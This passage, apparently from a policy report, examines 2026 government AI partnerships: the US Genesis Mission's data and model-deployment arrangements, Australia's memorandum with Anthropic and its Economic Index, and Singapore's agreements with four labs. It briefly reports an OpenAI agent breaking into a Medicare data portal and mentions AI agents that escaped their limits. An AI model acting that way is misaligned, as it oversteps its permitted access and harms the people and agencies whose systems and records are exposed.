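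The request also set out some of the vetting rules. The department excludes any "entity of concern", a legal category that includes companies tied to the Chinese military. A partner must notify the department before changing its board, or taking on investors or debts linked to a "foreign country of concern". The review continues throughout the project, the department can end the project if it finds a serious risk, and nobody can appeal the result of a review.

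In March 2026, one group was still drafting language for "lightweight agreements" with industry and another was writing the plan for cybersecurity and vetting users, according to the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!* (2026). Two months later Dana Grisham of Sandia, who helps lead the mission's data team, gave a progress talk, *AI as a National Instrument for Science, Energy, and Security* (Grisham, 2026), that put data use agreements at the top of a list of "major challenges". The agreements were a problem with universities and companies, and also between the laboratories themselves.

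Grisham plans to leave each dataset with the people who know it. A fusion laboratory, for instance, would register its data in a shared catalogue but still look after it and decide who could use it. A "data contract" would set the requirements for taking part. The Department of Energy also wants the data to come with a record of its origin, licensing terms and a way to audit its use.

### Bringing the model to the data

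A laboratory can use a company's model by sending its data to the company's computers or by having the company install the model on the laboratory's computers.

A laboratory that sends its data to a company has to rely on a contract to make the company delete the data and not train on it. The laboratory can keep its data on site if the company sends its model there instead, but the company then takes more of the risk because the laboratory holds the model's weights, the billions of numbers produced by training. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without paying to train it. Companies therefore have good reason to send models only to customers with excellent security, and a nuclear weapons laboratory is an obvious candidate.

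OpenAI installed its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. Researchers at Livermore and Sandia, the other two weapons laboratories, can also use them. OpenAI hasn't named the datasets the models work on, but such a system could help with one of the mission's official challenges. The department wants to digitise eight decades of nuclear research records, some of them classified, including handwritten notes and images from weapons tests.

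Suppose a metallurgist at Los Alamos wants to know whether a certain alloy has ever cracked in storage. She types the question into a program on the supercomputer. The program searches the archive and gives 200 pages that look relevant to the model, which runs on the same machine. The model writes an answer with page references, and she checks those pages. Pasting classified pages into an ordinary commercial chatbot would be a serious breach, but here the archive never leaves Los Alamos, and OpenAI doesn't need to see the question or the answer.

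Reading the pages to answer one question didn't change the model's weights, so it retains nothing from them permanently. If Los Alamos later wanted a model that knew the archive better, it could fine-tune this one by training it further on the archive. Someone who questioned the fine-tuned model cleverly might then extract parts of classified records, so OpenAI couldn't simply remove the new weights from the laboratory. The laboratory would own the archive and OpenAI the original model, so they would need an agreement about the fine-tuned version.

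Keeping the data in-house also doesn't prevent what Grisham's slides call "mosaic effects", in which harmless documents reveal a secret when combined. An AI agent can read thousands of reports in the day a person might take to read ten, so a rule that is safe for people may be too loose for agents. Grisham listed this as an unsolved problem.

A related method, federated learning, helps when several organisations have sensitive data. The National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR) has worked on it with electricity companies. Each company trains a copy of a model on its own records and sends back only the changes to the model, which the laboratory combines. These changes can still reveal a little about the records, but much less than handing over the records would.

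The Genesis platform won't always bring the model to the data. Grisham's diagrams show some models running on laboratory computers and others in a commercial cloud, with three levels of security. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Infrastructure Team* promises a system that can work in "open, restricted, and classified environments". For open data, such as published measurements of the night sky, it hardly matters whose computer the model runs on.

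### Progress by late 2026

The department showed the platform to the public on 22 July 2026, a month before the order's deadline. The demonstration was a recorded video, which disappointed some of the audience, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026). In the video, a researcher logs in once, picks a model and gets a key to use it, with "no waiting on procurement". The platform also offers datasets from the national laboratories. GovCIO Media reported that the first round of funding would give 342 organisations, including some private companies, access to the shared cloud behind the platform.

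The department has also spent its own money on this. In December 2025 Gil announced the first $320 million, partly to start turning decades of laboratory records into usable datasets, FedScoop reported. Another $293 million was for research teams, which submitted more than 5,000 proposals. The department chose 278 of them in July, and its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026) put the first-year total at 297 projects.

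Companies have promised much more. In July the Department of Energy (2026) counted over $800 million in commitments from members of the Genesis Mission Consortium, which it had launched in February to work with industry. In October, eleven partners committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, including $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI, with Anthropic and Google also contributing (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). Companies set the price of their own credits, which cost them less than face value to provide, so these totals probably overstate what they are giving up.

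There is much less to report on science. Besides OpenAI's models at Los Alamos, Anthropic has introduced Claude at Livermore, but it didn't say in its announcement which data the scientists use or whose computers run the model. Anthropic and the government's nuclear security agency had also built a classifier for nuclear risks before the mission began. No published discovery seems to have come out of the December memoranda yet. It's a little early to expect one, because most of the projects chosen in July are small nine-month projects that won't finish until about spring 2027.

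The secretary's first annual report to the president was due by 24 November 2026. It has to cover publications, "measurable scientific advances" and the results of partnerships with companies, but the order doesn't require anyone to publish it. IFP, a Washington think tank, wants Congress to demand clearer goals for the mission before supporting it. That seems right, since whether "scientific productivity" doubles could depend on how the department measures it.

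### Who gains from public data

Taxpayers paid for the laboratories' data over decades. If a few AI companies train on it now, they could still have better models long after the mission ends, and a company founded in 2030 would have to compete with them.

The companies may also gain feedback from scientists, which could be more valuable than datasets. In 2025 more than 1,000 scientists at nine laboratories spent a session testing AI models on problems from their own fields, and OpenAI says their structured feedback will inform future systems. Anthropic plans to use what it learns from its work with the department in developing its tools. Grisham's slides include a proposal to store "every 'thought' and response" on the platform, along with the corrections people make, partly to refine models. A record of a fusion physicist correcting a model's reasoning line by line is hard to get anywhere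 else. Nothing suggests that the companies will receive the platform's records, but the department should decide whether they can before millions of records accumulate.

Brian Spears, the mission's technical director, came closest to answering for the department when he said the platform "levels the playing field" for participating institutions. A small university gets the same models as a famous one. According to ANS's *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects*, universities lead 168 of the first 278 projects, national laboratories 87 and companies only 19. The Department of Energy expects funded teams to publish their data when a project ends. The law behind its request for information also requires the department to provide the resulting models to the scientific community.

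This is a good answer for scientists, but the complaint is about AI companies. The department can point out that its 24 signatories include fierce rivals, and that it wants products to be "architecture-agnostic", presumably so that they don't depend on one supplier's technology. The platform also uses open protocols, which should make it easier to swap models. But most of the companies on the list are large or very well funded, and a new one would struggle to match $200 million in credits. When the credits run out, many teams will have spent years building their work around one company's model, and some will pay to keep it rather than start again.

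The department is in a strong position to ask for more, because nobody else has this data. It could offer the same training terms to every American company that passes the vetting, and ask for low-cost access to the improved models in return. It has already considered another kind of condition, suggesting in its request for information that companies might have to release new models in the United States first and then share them with allies. Japan has since agreed to a $1 billion information-sharing partnership with the department under the mission, according to Axios.

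## Australia and Anthropic: data that the lab gives the government

Under Australia's agreement with Anthropic, data mostly moves from the company to the government, whereas in the United States AI companies want access to the national laboratories' data. Anthropic has data on how Australians use its Claude models, and the government wants to use it to study the economy. Tim Ayres, the industry and science minister, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the agreement, a memorandum, on 1 April 2026. It was the first under the National AI Plan, a December 2025 strategy in which the government promised to seek such agreements with leading AI companies.

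### What the memorandum covers

Two days before the signing, an Australian Treasury briefing (2026) described the memorandum as an "umbrella" under which the two sides could negotiate more detailed arrangements. Most of the memorandum's clauses therefore only name a subject for cooperation.

The two sides intend to hold technical exchanges with bodies such as Australia's AI Safety Institute to build a shared understanding of new models' capabilities and risks. Anthropic promised more in its own announcement, including joint safety evaluations, but the signed text doesn't mention them and gives the institute no right to test a model before release.

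The text and Anthropic's account also differ on the Anthropic Economic Index. The text mentions only drawing on the index, while Anthropic says it "will share" index data with the government. Anthropic already publishes much of that data, so the promise adds little unless Australia gets figures that nobody else gets.

In the firmest clause, Anthropic says it "will align" its Australian operations with data centre expectations that the government had published nine days earlier. Among other things, the government expects developers to fund their own renewable electricity, use recycled or non-potable water and give local startups cheap access. Anthropic had no data centre deal in Australia yet, so the promise cost it nothing at the time.

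Anthropic will also support skills training and give local researchers access to its infrastructure. It will work with the public service on finding practical uses of AI and on "ensuring Anthropic models reflect democratic values", though the memorandum doesn't explain how anyone would check whether they do.

Four research institutions share Anthropic's AUD 3 million in credits. A medical team at the Australian National University is analysing genetic sequences to study rare diseases. The Garvan Institute and a partner centre want to automate the genetic analysis that delays diagnosis for many children with rare conditions. The Murdoch Children's Research Institute will look for treatments for childhood heart disease, and Curtin University will use Claude across several fields. These projects could send Australian data to Anthropic, including sensitive data such as sick children's genomes.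 Anthropic's announcement doesn't cover where Claude would process the data or how long the company would keep it. The memorandum has no rule on personal data either, so patients must rely on privacy law and the institutes' contracts.

Microsoft signed a similar memorandum on 23 April. The text published by the Australian Government (2026) has no clause on usage data, even though Microsoft's products are widely used in Australian offices. It goes further than Anthropic's on one safety topic, joint research into emotional dependence on companion chatbots, especially among young people. Microsoft already had a supply arrangement with the Commonwealth, while Anthropic was only just opening its Sydney office. The memorandum makes that arrangement the channel for Microsoft's work with the public service.

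### How the Economic Index works

If a farm manager in Queensland asks Claude how much fertiliser to put on a sorghum field, that conversation could become part of the index in three steps.

For the Australian results, Anthropic first sampled a million conversations from Claude.ai, its public chat service, dated between 5 and 12 February 2026. About 16,000 of them came from Australia. Since its June edition, Anthropic (2026) has instead sampled some conversations every day, which lets it track use by the hour.

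Next, it groups the conversations without having staff read them. According to the research catalogue Empirical Economics of AI, the index uses an Anthropic system called Clio. A model summarizes each conversation, leaving out names and other identifying details. Software groups similar summaries, and a model labels each group. The farm manager's conversation might go in a group called "advice on growing crops". The system drops groups with too few users, because a very unusual request could identify the person who made it.

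Finally, a model matches the conversation to a task in O*NET, an American database that divides 923 occupations into roughly 20,000 tasks. It starts with broad categories and moves to narrower ones, so the fertiliser question might be matched to a task that farm managers perform. Other classifiers (models that sort text into categories) label the conversation as work, study or personal, and estimate how much the user left for Claude to decide and how long a skilled professional would have needed without AI.

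To compare countries, Anthropic divides a country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population. A score of 1 means the two shares are equal. Australia had 1.6% of use and a score of 4.1, so the population share used in the calculation must be about 0.4%.

### The Australian results

That score put Australia seventh in the world, behind Singapore, Israel, Luxembourg, Switzerland, the United States and Canada. Anthropic's *How Australia Uses Claude* (2026) classed 46% of Australian conversations as work, 47% as personal and 7% as coursework. Computing and mathematical tasks were still the largest category, but their share was 8 percentage points below the global level. Australians used Claude more for management, office work and various personal requests. A typical Australian task would have taken a professional 2.7 hours without AI, compared with 3.3 hours across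 all countries.

Use varied a lot between states. In the table, a state's score compares its use with its share of Australia's working-age population. The last column is an estimate from the published percentages.

| State or territory | Share of Australian conversations | Score | Conversations in the sample |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New South Wales | 37.2% | 1.20 | About 6,000 |
| Victoria | 30.8% | 1.19 | About 4,900 |
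| Queensland | 17.7% | Below 1 | About 2,800 |
| Western Australia | 7.6% | 0.68 | About 1,200 |
| South Australia | 4.6% | Below 1 | About 700 |
| Australian Capital Territory | 1.4% | Below 1 | About 200 |
| Tasmania | 0.6% | 0.32 | About 100 |
| Northern Territory | 0.1% | 0.12 | About 16 |

The Northern Territory's score depends on so few conversations that one busy user could have changed it noticeably.

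Australia's rank in Claude use per capita has also changed. It was third in a 2025 edition and fourth in the one Anthropic quoted when it announced its Sydney office in March. By July it was first, with more than six times the expected use, according to *Australia tops Claude usage per capita, Anthropic says* (Tarre, 2026). Australians may have increased their use by half in a few months, but Anthropic also changed its sampling in that time, and it's hard to tell from outside how much of the jump comes from that.

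### What a ministry can learn from one company's users

The index is faster and much more detailed than official statistics usually are. If conversations about assessing insurance claims doubled in three months, the government might notice a change in that work long before it appeared in employment figures. The index can also show whether people hand whole tasks to Claude or work through them with it, which would be hard to measure well with a survey.

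The data is much weaker on the economy as a whole, because people who use Claude differ from people who use ChatGPT or Copilot, and from people who use nothing. Advertising also changes who uses Claude. PPC Land reported that a Super Bowl campaign brought in many first-time users around the time of the February sample. The time of year matters too. Future Campus' *AI Assisted Homework Helps Australia To Global Lead in AI Usage* (2026) put homework at 9.3% of Australian use, the largest single category. Coursework was only 7% of the February sample, but most Australian universities were still on summer break that week.

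The index is hard to use for a single industry such as mining, which is part of the memorandum's natural resources sector. Western Australia has most of the country's big mines and the highest output per person of any state, yet its score is only 0.68. An official might conclude from this score that miners are slow to adopt AI and design a programme to help them.

The data can't support that conclusion. Of the roughly 1,200 conversations from Western Australia, about 550 would be for work if the state matched the national average. If one in ten of those came from people in mining, the official would have 55 conversations, on work ranging from geology to payroll. Anthropic could identify only 171 distinct tasks in the whole Australian sample, against 3,258 worldwide, so most specialised mining work probably doesn't appear.

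Even a larger sample wouldn't show which industries users work in, because the index sorts conversations by task and the catalogue entry gives its industry classification as "None". An accountant at an iron ore company looks the same in the data as an accountant at a bank. Tasks don't reliably show a user's occupation either. In Anthropic's own survey of Claude users, 23% of respondents were managers, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions, presumably because managers also ask Claude to write emails and fix spreadsheets.

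The state figures also cover only Claude.ai. If a mining company built Claude into its own maintenance software, the figures would not include that use, nor do they include the driverless trucks that the big iron ore companies run. Western Australia's mining industry could therefore use a great deal of AI even if use of Claude.ai in the state is low.

The government could get closer to an answer by asking Anthropic for figures on its business customers in mining, with small groups removed for privacy. It could then compare them with official productivity statistics and ask the mining companies which other AI tools they use. But the memorandum doesn't entitle the government to any particular figure. Anthropic chooses what to measure and publish, and it sells the product that the figures describe, so a ministry couldn't easily discover a result that the company had decided to leave out. This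 doesn't make the index dishonest, and Anthropic publishes a good deal that is unflattering or dull.

The best-documented official use of the index came before the signing, when Treasury cited public data from it in a briefing, including Australia's rank and the most common requests, such as drafting emails and fixing IT problems. It isn't known whether Anthropic has since given the government anything unpublished. The government also has other sources. In July the employment department published its own analysis of AI and the labour market, in which it found that graduate employment was high and software jobs were growing.

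### The closing clause

The British clauses against preferential treatment cover only procurement, but Australia's also covers grants and "regulatory decisions". Microsoft's memorandum has nearly the same wording.

If Anthropic asks for a favour, an official deciding on a data centre or a foreign investment can point to the clause and reply that the company gave up any claim to special treatment. But the clause has no legal force, so a competitor couldn't rely on it alone to challenge a decision. It also doesn't cover the most valuable kind of help. "Preferential" means better than others get, so the government could still give Anthropic what it wanted through a weak safety law or a generous copyright exception, which would benefit every AI company equally.

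### Does a partner regulate less strictly?

Critics of these agreements think that a government which works with a lab will go easier on it. The argument needs four premises:

1. The partnership gives the government things it values, such as investment, technical knowledge and good publicity.
2. The lab can take them away cheaply, since the memorandum isn't binding.
3. Strict rules make the lab more likely to do so.
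4. Ministers foresee this and choose weaker rules than they would have chosen without the partnership.

The first two premises are true of Australia. The third has some support, at least for investment. Before the treasurer, Jim Chalmers, met Amodei, officials warned him that Anthropic would call its investment "contingent on clarity of copyright settings", according to a briefing note quoted in the Deccan Chronicle. The fourth premise is the hardest to establish because it requires knowing what the government would have done otherwise. A government keen on AI investment might both sign memoranda and write light rules, without either causing the other.

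Australia's decision on mandatory AI rules looks like an example of this. Former industry minister Ed Husic had planned ten mandatory "guardrails" for AI, but the National AI Plan of 2 December 2025 shelved them. Johnson (2025), in *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan*, described this as giving business what it wanted. The Canberra Daily reported that Labor also decided to rely on existing laws rather than pass a separate AI law, and promised AUD 29.9 million for a safety institute. These decisions came four months before the memorandum, so it can't have caused them. The plan also contained the policy of signing agreements with AI companies, which suggests that the government shelved the guardrails and sought agreements for the same reason, to attract those companies.

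The government announced stricter rules after the signing. On 15 July, Prime Minister Albanese announced mandatory national standards in *AI in Australia's interests* (2026). His plan would turn the data centre expectations into law, making the firmest promise in Anthropic's memorandum redundant. In September the government learned that in June an OpenAI agent had broken into a data portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. On 10 November Albanese said that frontier AI companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, keep security controls in place throughout development and report incidents quickly. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reported that a new regulator would be able to impose significant penalties.

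This is fairly good evidence against the strong form of the argument, since a partnership that had captured the government should have prevented it. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the legislation isn't due until early 2027 and the toughest proposals came only in response to a break-in at a government website. The Queenslander's *Good cop, bad cop* (2026) described ministers as trying to punish poor safety without discouraging investment, so the pressure in the third premise remains.

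### The copyright dispute

Copyright is a better test because Anthropic had a specific request and a lot of money to offer. Training a model involves copying huge amounts of text, which in Australia generally requires the copyright owner's permission. A text and data mining exception would remove that requirement, but the attorney-general, Michelle Rowland, ruled one out in October 2025.

Anthropic has tied a possible AUD 21.6 billion of investment in Australia to certainty about copyright. Australasian Lawyer's *Anthropic ties $21.6bn Australian investment to copyright certainty* reported that the company asked for clarity rather than an outright exemption, partly because the "long tail" of small rights holders is hard to find and pay. Four days after the signing, The Australian's *Don't Fall for AI Lobbying Blitz to Strip-Mine Culture* (2026) accused Anthropic of striking a safety deal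 while secretly lobbying against creators' protections.

Treasury's briefing is the best evidence of officials' thinking at the time, and it suggests they were not softening their position. Treasury advised Chalmers to encourage Anthropic to keep negotiating licences with large rights holders under existing law. It also disputed the company's claim that American law already allowed such training, noting that 81 AI copyright lawsuits were under way in the United States.

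In July Albanese took an even harder line, calling any use of Australian work for training without the artist's control "theft". Then the government seemed to retreat. Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026) described two options in confidential consultation papers that an independent senator, David Pocock, tabled in September. Under one, AI companies could train on any unprotected Australian work once they had deals with enough rights companies. Under the other, they would pay industry bodies for licences that also covered creators who weren't members. Under both, creators who objected would have to protect their work digitally. Michaelia Cash, for the opposition, called this a text and data mining exception "with an opt-out bolted on".

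She has a point, though the proposals require payment, which a plain exception would not. The Digital Creators Coalition (2026), an alliance of creative industry groups, complained that the government had reversed its position within a month although nothing material had changed. The dispute continued in mid-November, when a former chair of Australia's competition regulator called for licensing negotiations or court intervention instead, according to Australasian Lawyer's *Former ACCC chair urges government to rethink proposed AI copyright reforms* (2026).

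The government has moved towards what the labs want on copyright, and officials are open about the reason. The attorney-general's department told a parliamentary inquiry in September that copyright was the "key concern" of frontier AI companies and that it had been asked to look at attracting investment. But companies can apply this pressure without a memorandum, because it comes from their investment. OpenAI made much the same threat that month, when an executive reportedly said it wasn't ready to discuss training models in Australia until the copyright problem was solved. The memorandum may have given Anthropic easier access to ministers, but no published document connects it to the change of policy.

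The government replies that working closely with the labs gives it more power over them. When the agreement was signed, Ayres said in a joint statement with the assistant minister, Andrew Charlton, that Australia was open for business "where investment aligns with Australia's priorities". The statement, *New agreement on AI collaboration with Anthropic* (Ayres and Charlton, 2026), also welcomed the promise on data centres. A deputy secretary in the prime minister's department told the inquiry that training models in Australia would bring "access and influence", and other officials expected it to help them win better payment for artists. This could work, but only if the government sets the rules first. Albanese warned in July that the country couldn't let companies build whatever they wanted and then try to reopen negotiations.

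Anthropic has responded politely and in general terms. A spokesman told de Silva, Shteyman and Ikonomou, in *New rules for AI as critics lash 'energy vampires'*, that the company respected the government's process and took seriously its responsibility to meet Australia's terms. In the same report, Lizzie O'Shea of the campaign group Digital Rights Watch asked for any deals with big technology companies to be made openly. Openness would help settle the argument about influence, because outsiders know about the copyright talks mainly from a released briefing and a leak.

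In September Anthropic signed its first Australian data centre deal, for part of a proposed site in Queensland that still needed council approval. Unless the law changes, the company is expected to run Claude there but not train it.

### What the AI Safety Institute has received

Neither Anthropic nor the AI Safety Institute seems to have published a joint evaluation or an account of what they have exchanged. The institute is new and has been hiring staff, including Australians who worked in Silicon Valley, so there may not be much to report yet.

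Other parts of the government have had mixed results from voluntary cooperation. Abigail Bradshaw, head of the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, told the September inquiry that the agency already had access to the most advanced frontier models. But she said it was learning about AI agents that had escaped their limits "largely through media reporting and voluntary conversations", as Information Age's *'Matter of urgency'* (2026) reported. She appeared to mean incidents involving agents from OpenAI and Anthropic. The safety institute may have heard more from Anthropic than the Directorate did, though the memorandum doesn't oblige the company to report incidents to either.

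Anthropic has said that its work with the Australian institute mirrors its arrangements in Britain, the United States and Japan. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that the company released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September without first submitting it to the British institute.

Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that, under the November proposals, Australia's institute would independently assess models, and companies that refused could face penalties. The institute is part of the industry department that signed the memoranda with Anthropic and Microsoft, so the department would be testing the models of companies it is also trying to attract. The new regulator could reduce that conflict if it is outside the department and can order tests itself.

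## Singapore: agreements with rival labs at the same time

Between May and October 2026, Singapore made agreements with four American technology companies that sell AI to much the same customers. On 20 May its digital ministry, MDDI, announced a partnership with Google and signed a memorandum with OpenAI. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates media and telecoms, signed a memorandum with Microsoft on 12 June, and the ministry signed another with Anthropic on 14 October.

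Unlike Australia, Singapore doesn't seem to have published any of the texts, so the table relies on announcements and press reports.

| | Google and Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Microsoft | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model testing | Safety benchmarks across languages, tests of AI agents | None announced | Joint tests and benchmarks, white paper on access to frontier models | Exchanges on evaluation, testing standards and incident response |
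| Public services | AI tools for teachers, possible work with public hospitals | Apps to change how citizens deal with public services | None announced | Responsible adoption in the public sector |
| Science | Research tools for the state agency A*STAR, training for scientists | Research partnerships with the education sector | Joint research on the safety of AI agents | Research on AI adoption and its effects |
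| Skills | Courses for teachers, jobseekers and startups | Bootcamp for software engineers, workshops for teachers | None announced | Local AI skills, help for small firms |
| Local offices | Larger engineering team, existing DeepMind lab | First applied AI lab outside the United States | None announced | New office |
| Figure | None for the whole partnership | More than S$300 million, more than 200 jobs | None | None |

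OpenAI gave no timeframe for spending its S$300 million (about US$235 million), according to *OpenAI, Nvidia and KPMG among major firms*, a page from Singapore's Economic Development Board (EDB). Much of the money will probably pay OpenAI's own staff. They will include forward-deployed engineers, who work with a customer's staff to build systems on OpenAI's models, so the lab will also help OpenAI sell its products. OpenAI also plans to work with the education ministry on tools for Mother Tongue lessons, which for most pupils are in Mandarin, Malay or Tamil (OpenAI, 2026).

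The only sums connected to Google's partnership are small and peripheral. Google.org, the company's charitable arm, is giving $7 million to an Asian health coalition, part of which will support research on outbreaks in Southeast Asia. Google DeepMind's *Strengthening Singapore's AI Future* (2026) also mentions a forecast that AI could add S$3.3 billion in economic value by 2040 through faster research, but nobody has promised that amount.

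Anthropic declined to say how many people it would employ in Singapore. When its office there opened, the company was advertising 12 local jobs in areas such as sales, marketing, recruitment and finance (Koh, 2026, *Anthropic signs MOU with Singapore on AI safety*).

### What Singapore learns about the models

Google and Singaporean agencies have already tested "computer use" agents, which operate a web browser much as a person would, on tasks such as testing software and applying for social assistance. Google DeepMind and IMDA are also researching safety benchmarks in several languages with MLCommons, an industry group that designs tests for AI.

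The Microsoft memorandum came two months after Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos Preview model to a chosen group of companies because the model was so good at finding security flaws. A government outside such a group has to defend its networks against a kind of attack it can't rehearse. IMDA and Microsoft will therefore write a white paper on how developers could give governments and infrastructure operators early access to a model for safety and security testing. According to TechNode Global, the paper will cover what those users need and what developers have to consider.

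Microsoft is an odd partner for the white paper because it has no say in who gets access to Mythos. IMDA told The Straits Times that Microsoft has its own large language model and also sells access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through its cloud. Microsoft therefore knows the problem as both a developer and a reseller, but the white paper will matter only if the labs with the strongest models accept its terms.

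When Anthropic signed its own memorandum with Singapore, its head of Asia-Pacific policy, Michael Sellitto, said that the country does not get priority access to unreleased models, though organisations there can apply to a verification programme for cybersecurity work. Google DeepMind, by contrast, promised Britain's AI Security Institute priority technical access. The institute's longer record of testing these companies' models may help explain the difference. Singapore's agreements with rival labs are probably not the reason, because Britain has signed with rival labs too.

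Sellitto also said that Anthropic would share information about cyber incidents as quickly as it responsibly could, which leaves Anthropic to decide what "responsibly" means. He was responding to K. Shanmugam, a senior minister, who had called for labs to report such incidents promptly.

### A*STAR's data on Google Cloud

The science part of Google's agreement centres on A*STAR, the state's main research agency. A*STAR plans to give its researchers AI tools on Google Cloud, including one that suggests hypotheses. According to MDDI, they will "draw insights from scientific datasets within a governed environment", which should help A*STAR protect its intellectual property. Google's *Accelerating AI impact in Singapore* has nearly the same wording.

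Neither announcement defines "governed environment", which in cloud computing usually means a closed-off account where the customer sets the rules. For example, a chemist at A*STAR who has tested 5,000 catalysts might want to know which to try next. She would load her results into A*STAR's account, where administrators have already decided which staff and tools may read them. The hypothesis tool would read the results there and propose twenty new catalysts for her to make in her own laboratory, and the system would record her request. A*STAR would normally keep the dataset and any discovery, while Google owns the computers and the model.

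A*STAR would put its data on Google's machines and rely on a contract and access controls to keep the company from accessing it, whereas Los Alamos runs the model on its own supercomputer. The announcements don't cover which country the data will be in, who holds the encryption keys, or whether Google may train on the data or on the researchers' questions. Cloud contracts with large organisations usually forbid such training without permission, so A*STAR's probably does too. A*STAR should be able to confirm this publicly and easily without revealing any science.

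Google can benefit from this without seeing the data. It presumably earns cloud fees, and a large group of scientists learns to do research with its tools. Google DeepMind and the National Research Foundation, the state research funder, are also training researchers to use DeepMind's Co-Scientist system. If A*STAR's scientists report which suggested hypotheses worked, Google also gets useful feedback.

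Singapore keeps its data but becomes somewhat less free to switch cloud providers. Copying files to another cloud is straightforward, though slow and sometimes expensive. Rebuilding the access rules, and the software that scientists have written around Google's tools, would take longer. A*STAR has a second supplier in Microsoft, with which it signed a memorandum on AI for manufacturing in April (A*STAR, 2026).

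In health care, Google gave AI Singapore, the national AI programme, access to its medical model MedGemma to help develop a national AI system for health, according to Google's *Expanding our AI investments in Singapore*. Anyone can download MedGemma's weights, so a hospital can run the model on its own computers and keep patient records on site. Google DeepMind may also work with public hospitals on an "AI co-clinician" that would support doctors and patients. So far the company describes it as drawing on clinical guidelines and scientific literature, though it might need real patient records at some stage.

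### Why small languages are a problem

Language models learn from text, and there is far more text online in English than in Burmese, Khmer or Lao. Developers also need examples of good answers to users' requests to turn a raw model into an assistant, and these are even scarcer in those three languages.

The way models split up text makes this worse. Before training, a developer fixes a list of tokens, the pieces of text the model works with. Strings that are common in the developer's sample get their own token. The English word "government" might be one token, while an equally common Burmese word might break into eight. Burmese speakers would pay more for the same message, wait longer for a reply and fit less text into one conversation. The model also has to learn the word's meaning from fragments.

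AI Singapore builds SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages. For the version based on Google's open model Gemma 3, its engineers tested the model's list of tokens on the region's languages and kept it unchanged. Finding training text was harder. According to Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore*, Gemma 3 had probably already trained on the good public text in widely used languages, and the engineers got better results in Indonesian from material the model had not seen. A government that wants to trade language data therefore has little to offer in a collection of public websites that a lab has already copied. An unpublished archive of interviews or court transcripts could be worth much more.

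AI Singapore had to generate some of its own example conversations. An AI agent checked whether a document could lead to a conversation, outlined one, wrote the dialogue and reviewed it. The engineers also rewrote good answers to make them worse, to teach the model which answers people prefer. Native speakers checked small batches of the training text and later judged the model's output.

A model's safeguards are also weaker in languages it handles poorly. Mark Pereira of AI Singapore says in *What Singapore's SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI* that developers do most safety training in English. Models are therefore worse at detecting harmful requests in Southeast Asian languages, and sometimes answer them. AI Singapore has trained a separate filter, SEA-Guard, to catch such requests.

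### What Google and AI Singapore give away

Google and AI Singapore have worked together on language data since well before the 2026 memorandum. In Project SEALD they set out to build translation models, find good ways of preparing training data and publish recipes for training on the region's languages. AI Singapore promised that the two would release the datasets and other results openly. They also created Aquarium, a website where people can find, discuss and contribute language data. William Tjhi of AI Singapore told Newsbytes.PH that Aquarium would map existing data so that researchers don't collect the same material twice. Google.org has promised another US$1 million for Aquarium.

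It is harder to tell how much they have released. An undated page, AI Singapore's *Southeast Asian Languages in One Network Data*, still describes the SEALD data as coming soon. AI Singapore publishes training datasets on Hugging Face that anyone can download, but *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, its technical description of a recent model, says the public datasets are subsets of a broader collection. Outsiders can therefore inspect and reuse much of the models' training data, though perhaps not all of it.

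A national library might license its newspaper archive exclusively to one lab for a fee. The library could limit what the lab does with the archive and charge again when the licence ends, but only that lab's models would improve, so speakers of the language would have only one good supplier. With an open release, every developer can train on the data, including a university that couldn't afford a licence and a company in China. The library earns nothing, and because it can't recall the files once people have copied them, it has to deal with copyright and personal details before it publishes.

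Google is therefore paying for data that its competitors can use, but US$1 million is very little for Google, and better data should improve its own products in a region of more than 680 million people. It also has more computing power than almost anyone else to train on the data. The open approach still seems right for Singapore, because its government wants every supplier's AI to handle Malay and Tamil well, and an exclusive licence would work against that.

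Iceland and Estonia, which also have small languages, have taken different approaches. In 2023 Iceland's government worked with OpenAI to improve GPT-4's Icelandic. Around 40 volunteers rated the model's answers, and OpenAI trained on their ratings. Icelanders quickly got a better product, but the improvement is in a model that OpenAI owns and has since replaced. Estonia has made national-language data available for developers to train on, which gives it less influence over any one model but leaves it with data that can still be used after those models are replaced. A country can do both, and ratings like Iceland's would be more useful if the government also published them.

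On 30 October 2026 Nanyang Technological University signed its own memorandum with Google, under which they will develop open datasets with AI Singapore. Xinhua's *NTU Singapore, Google deepen AI collaboration* (2026) reported that the plans also include a secure research sandbox on Google Cloud and work on "sovereign AI" models. In SEA-LION's case, Singapore controls the data it adds, the tests and the finished model, but not the base model, which another developer trained at far greater expense.

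### Signing with everyone

In July, MDDI answered Kenneth Tiong's question about access to American models by saying that it wants to keep a variety of models available by working with several companies. It added that only a small share of demand requires a frontier model, and that capable models are already available for most of the rest. The Next Web's *OpenAI plants its first overseas applied-AI lab in Singapore* had similarly described the Google and OpenAI announcements in May as a deliberate way to avoid depending on either company.

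Signing with several labs should help Singapore bargain. A ministry that is talking to Google can ask OpenAI for more. OpenAI's S$300 million came on the same day as Google's announcement, though there is no proof that the rivalry raised the sum. The Next Web argued that Singapore's own market is too small to justify a 200-person lab, which makes sense only if the engineers serve the wider region. If so, Singapore's bargaining power comes mostly from its position as a regional hub, which it can use in negotiations with each lab.

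Signing with rival labs also gives the government substitutes. More than 1,500 officers at GovTech, the government's technology agency, use Anthropic's Claude Code to build and maintain digital services. OpenAI's Codex does similar work, and OpenAI already provides it for training Singapore's tech workers. If Anthropic doubled its prices, GovTech could probably switch most of its programmers to Codex within weeks. Replacing the model behind an assistant that answers citizens' questions about benefits would take longer, because officials would have to test the new model in every language they offer.

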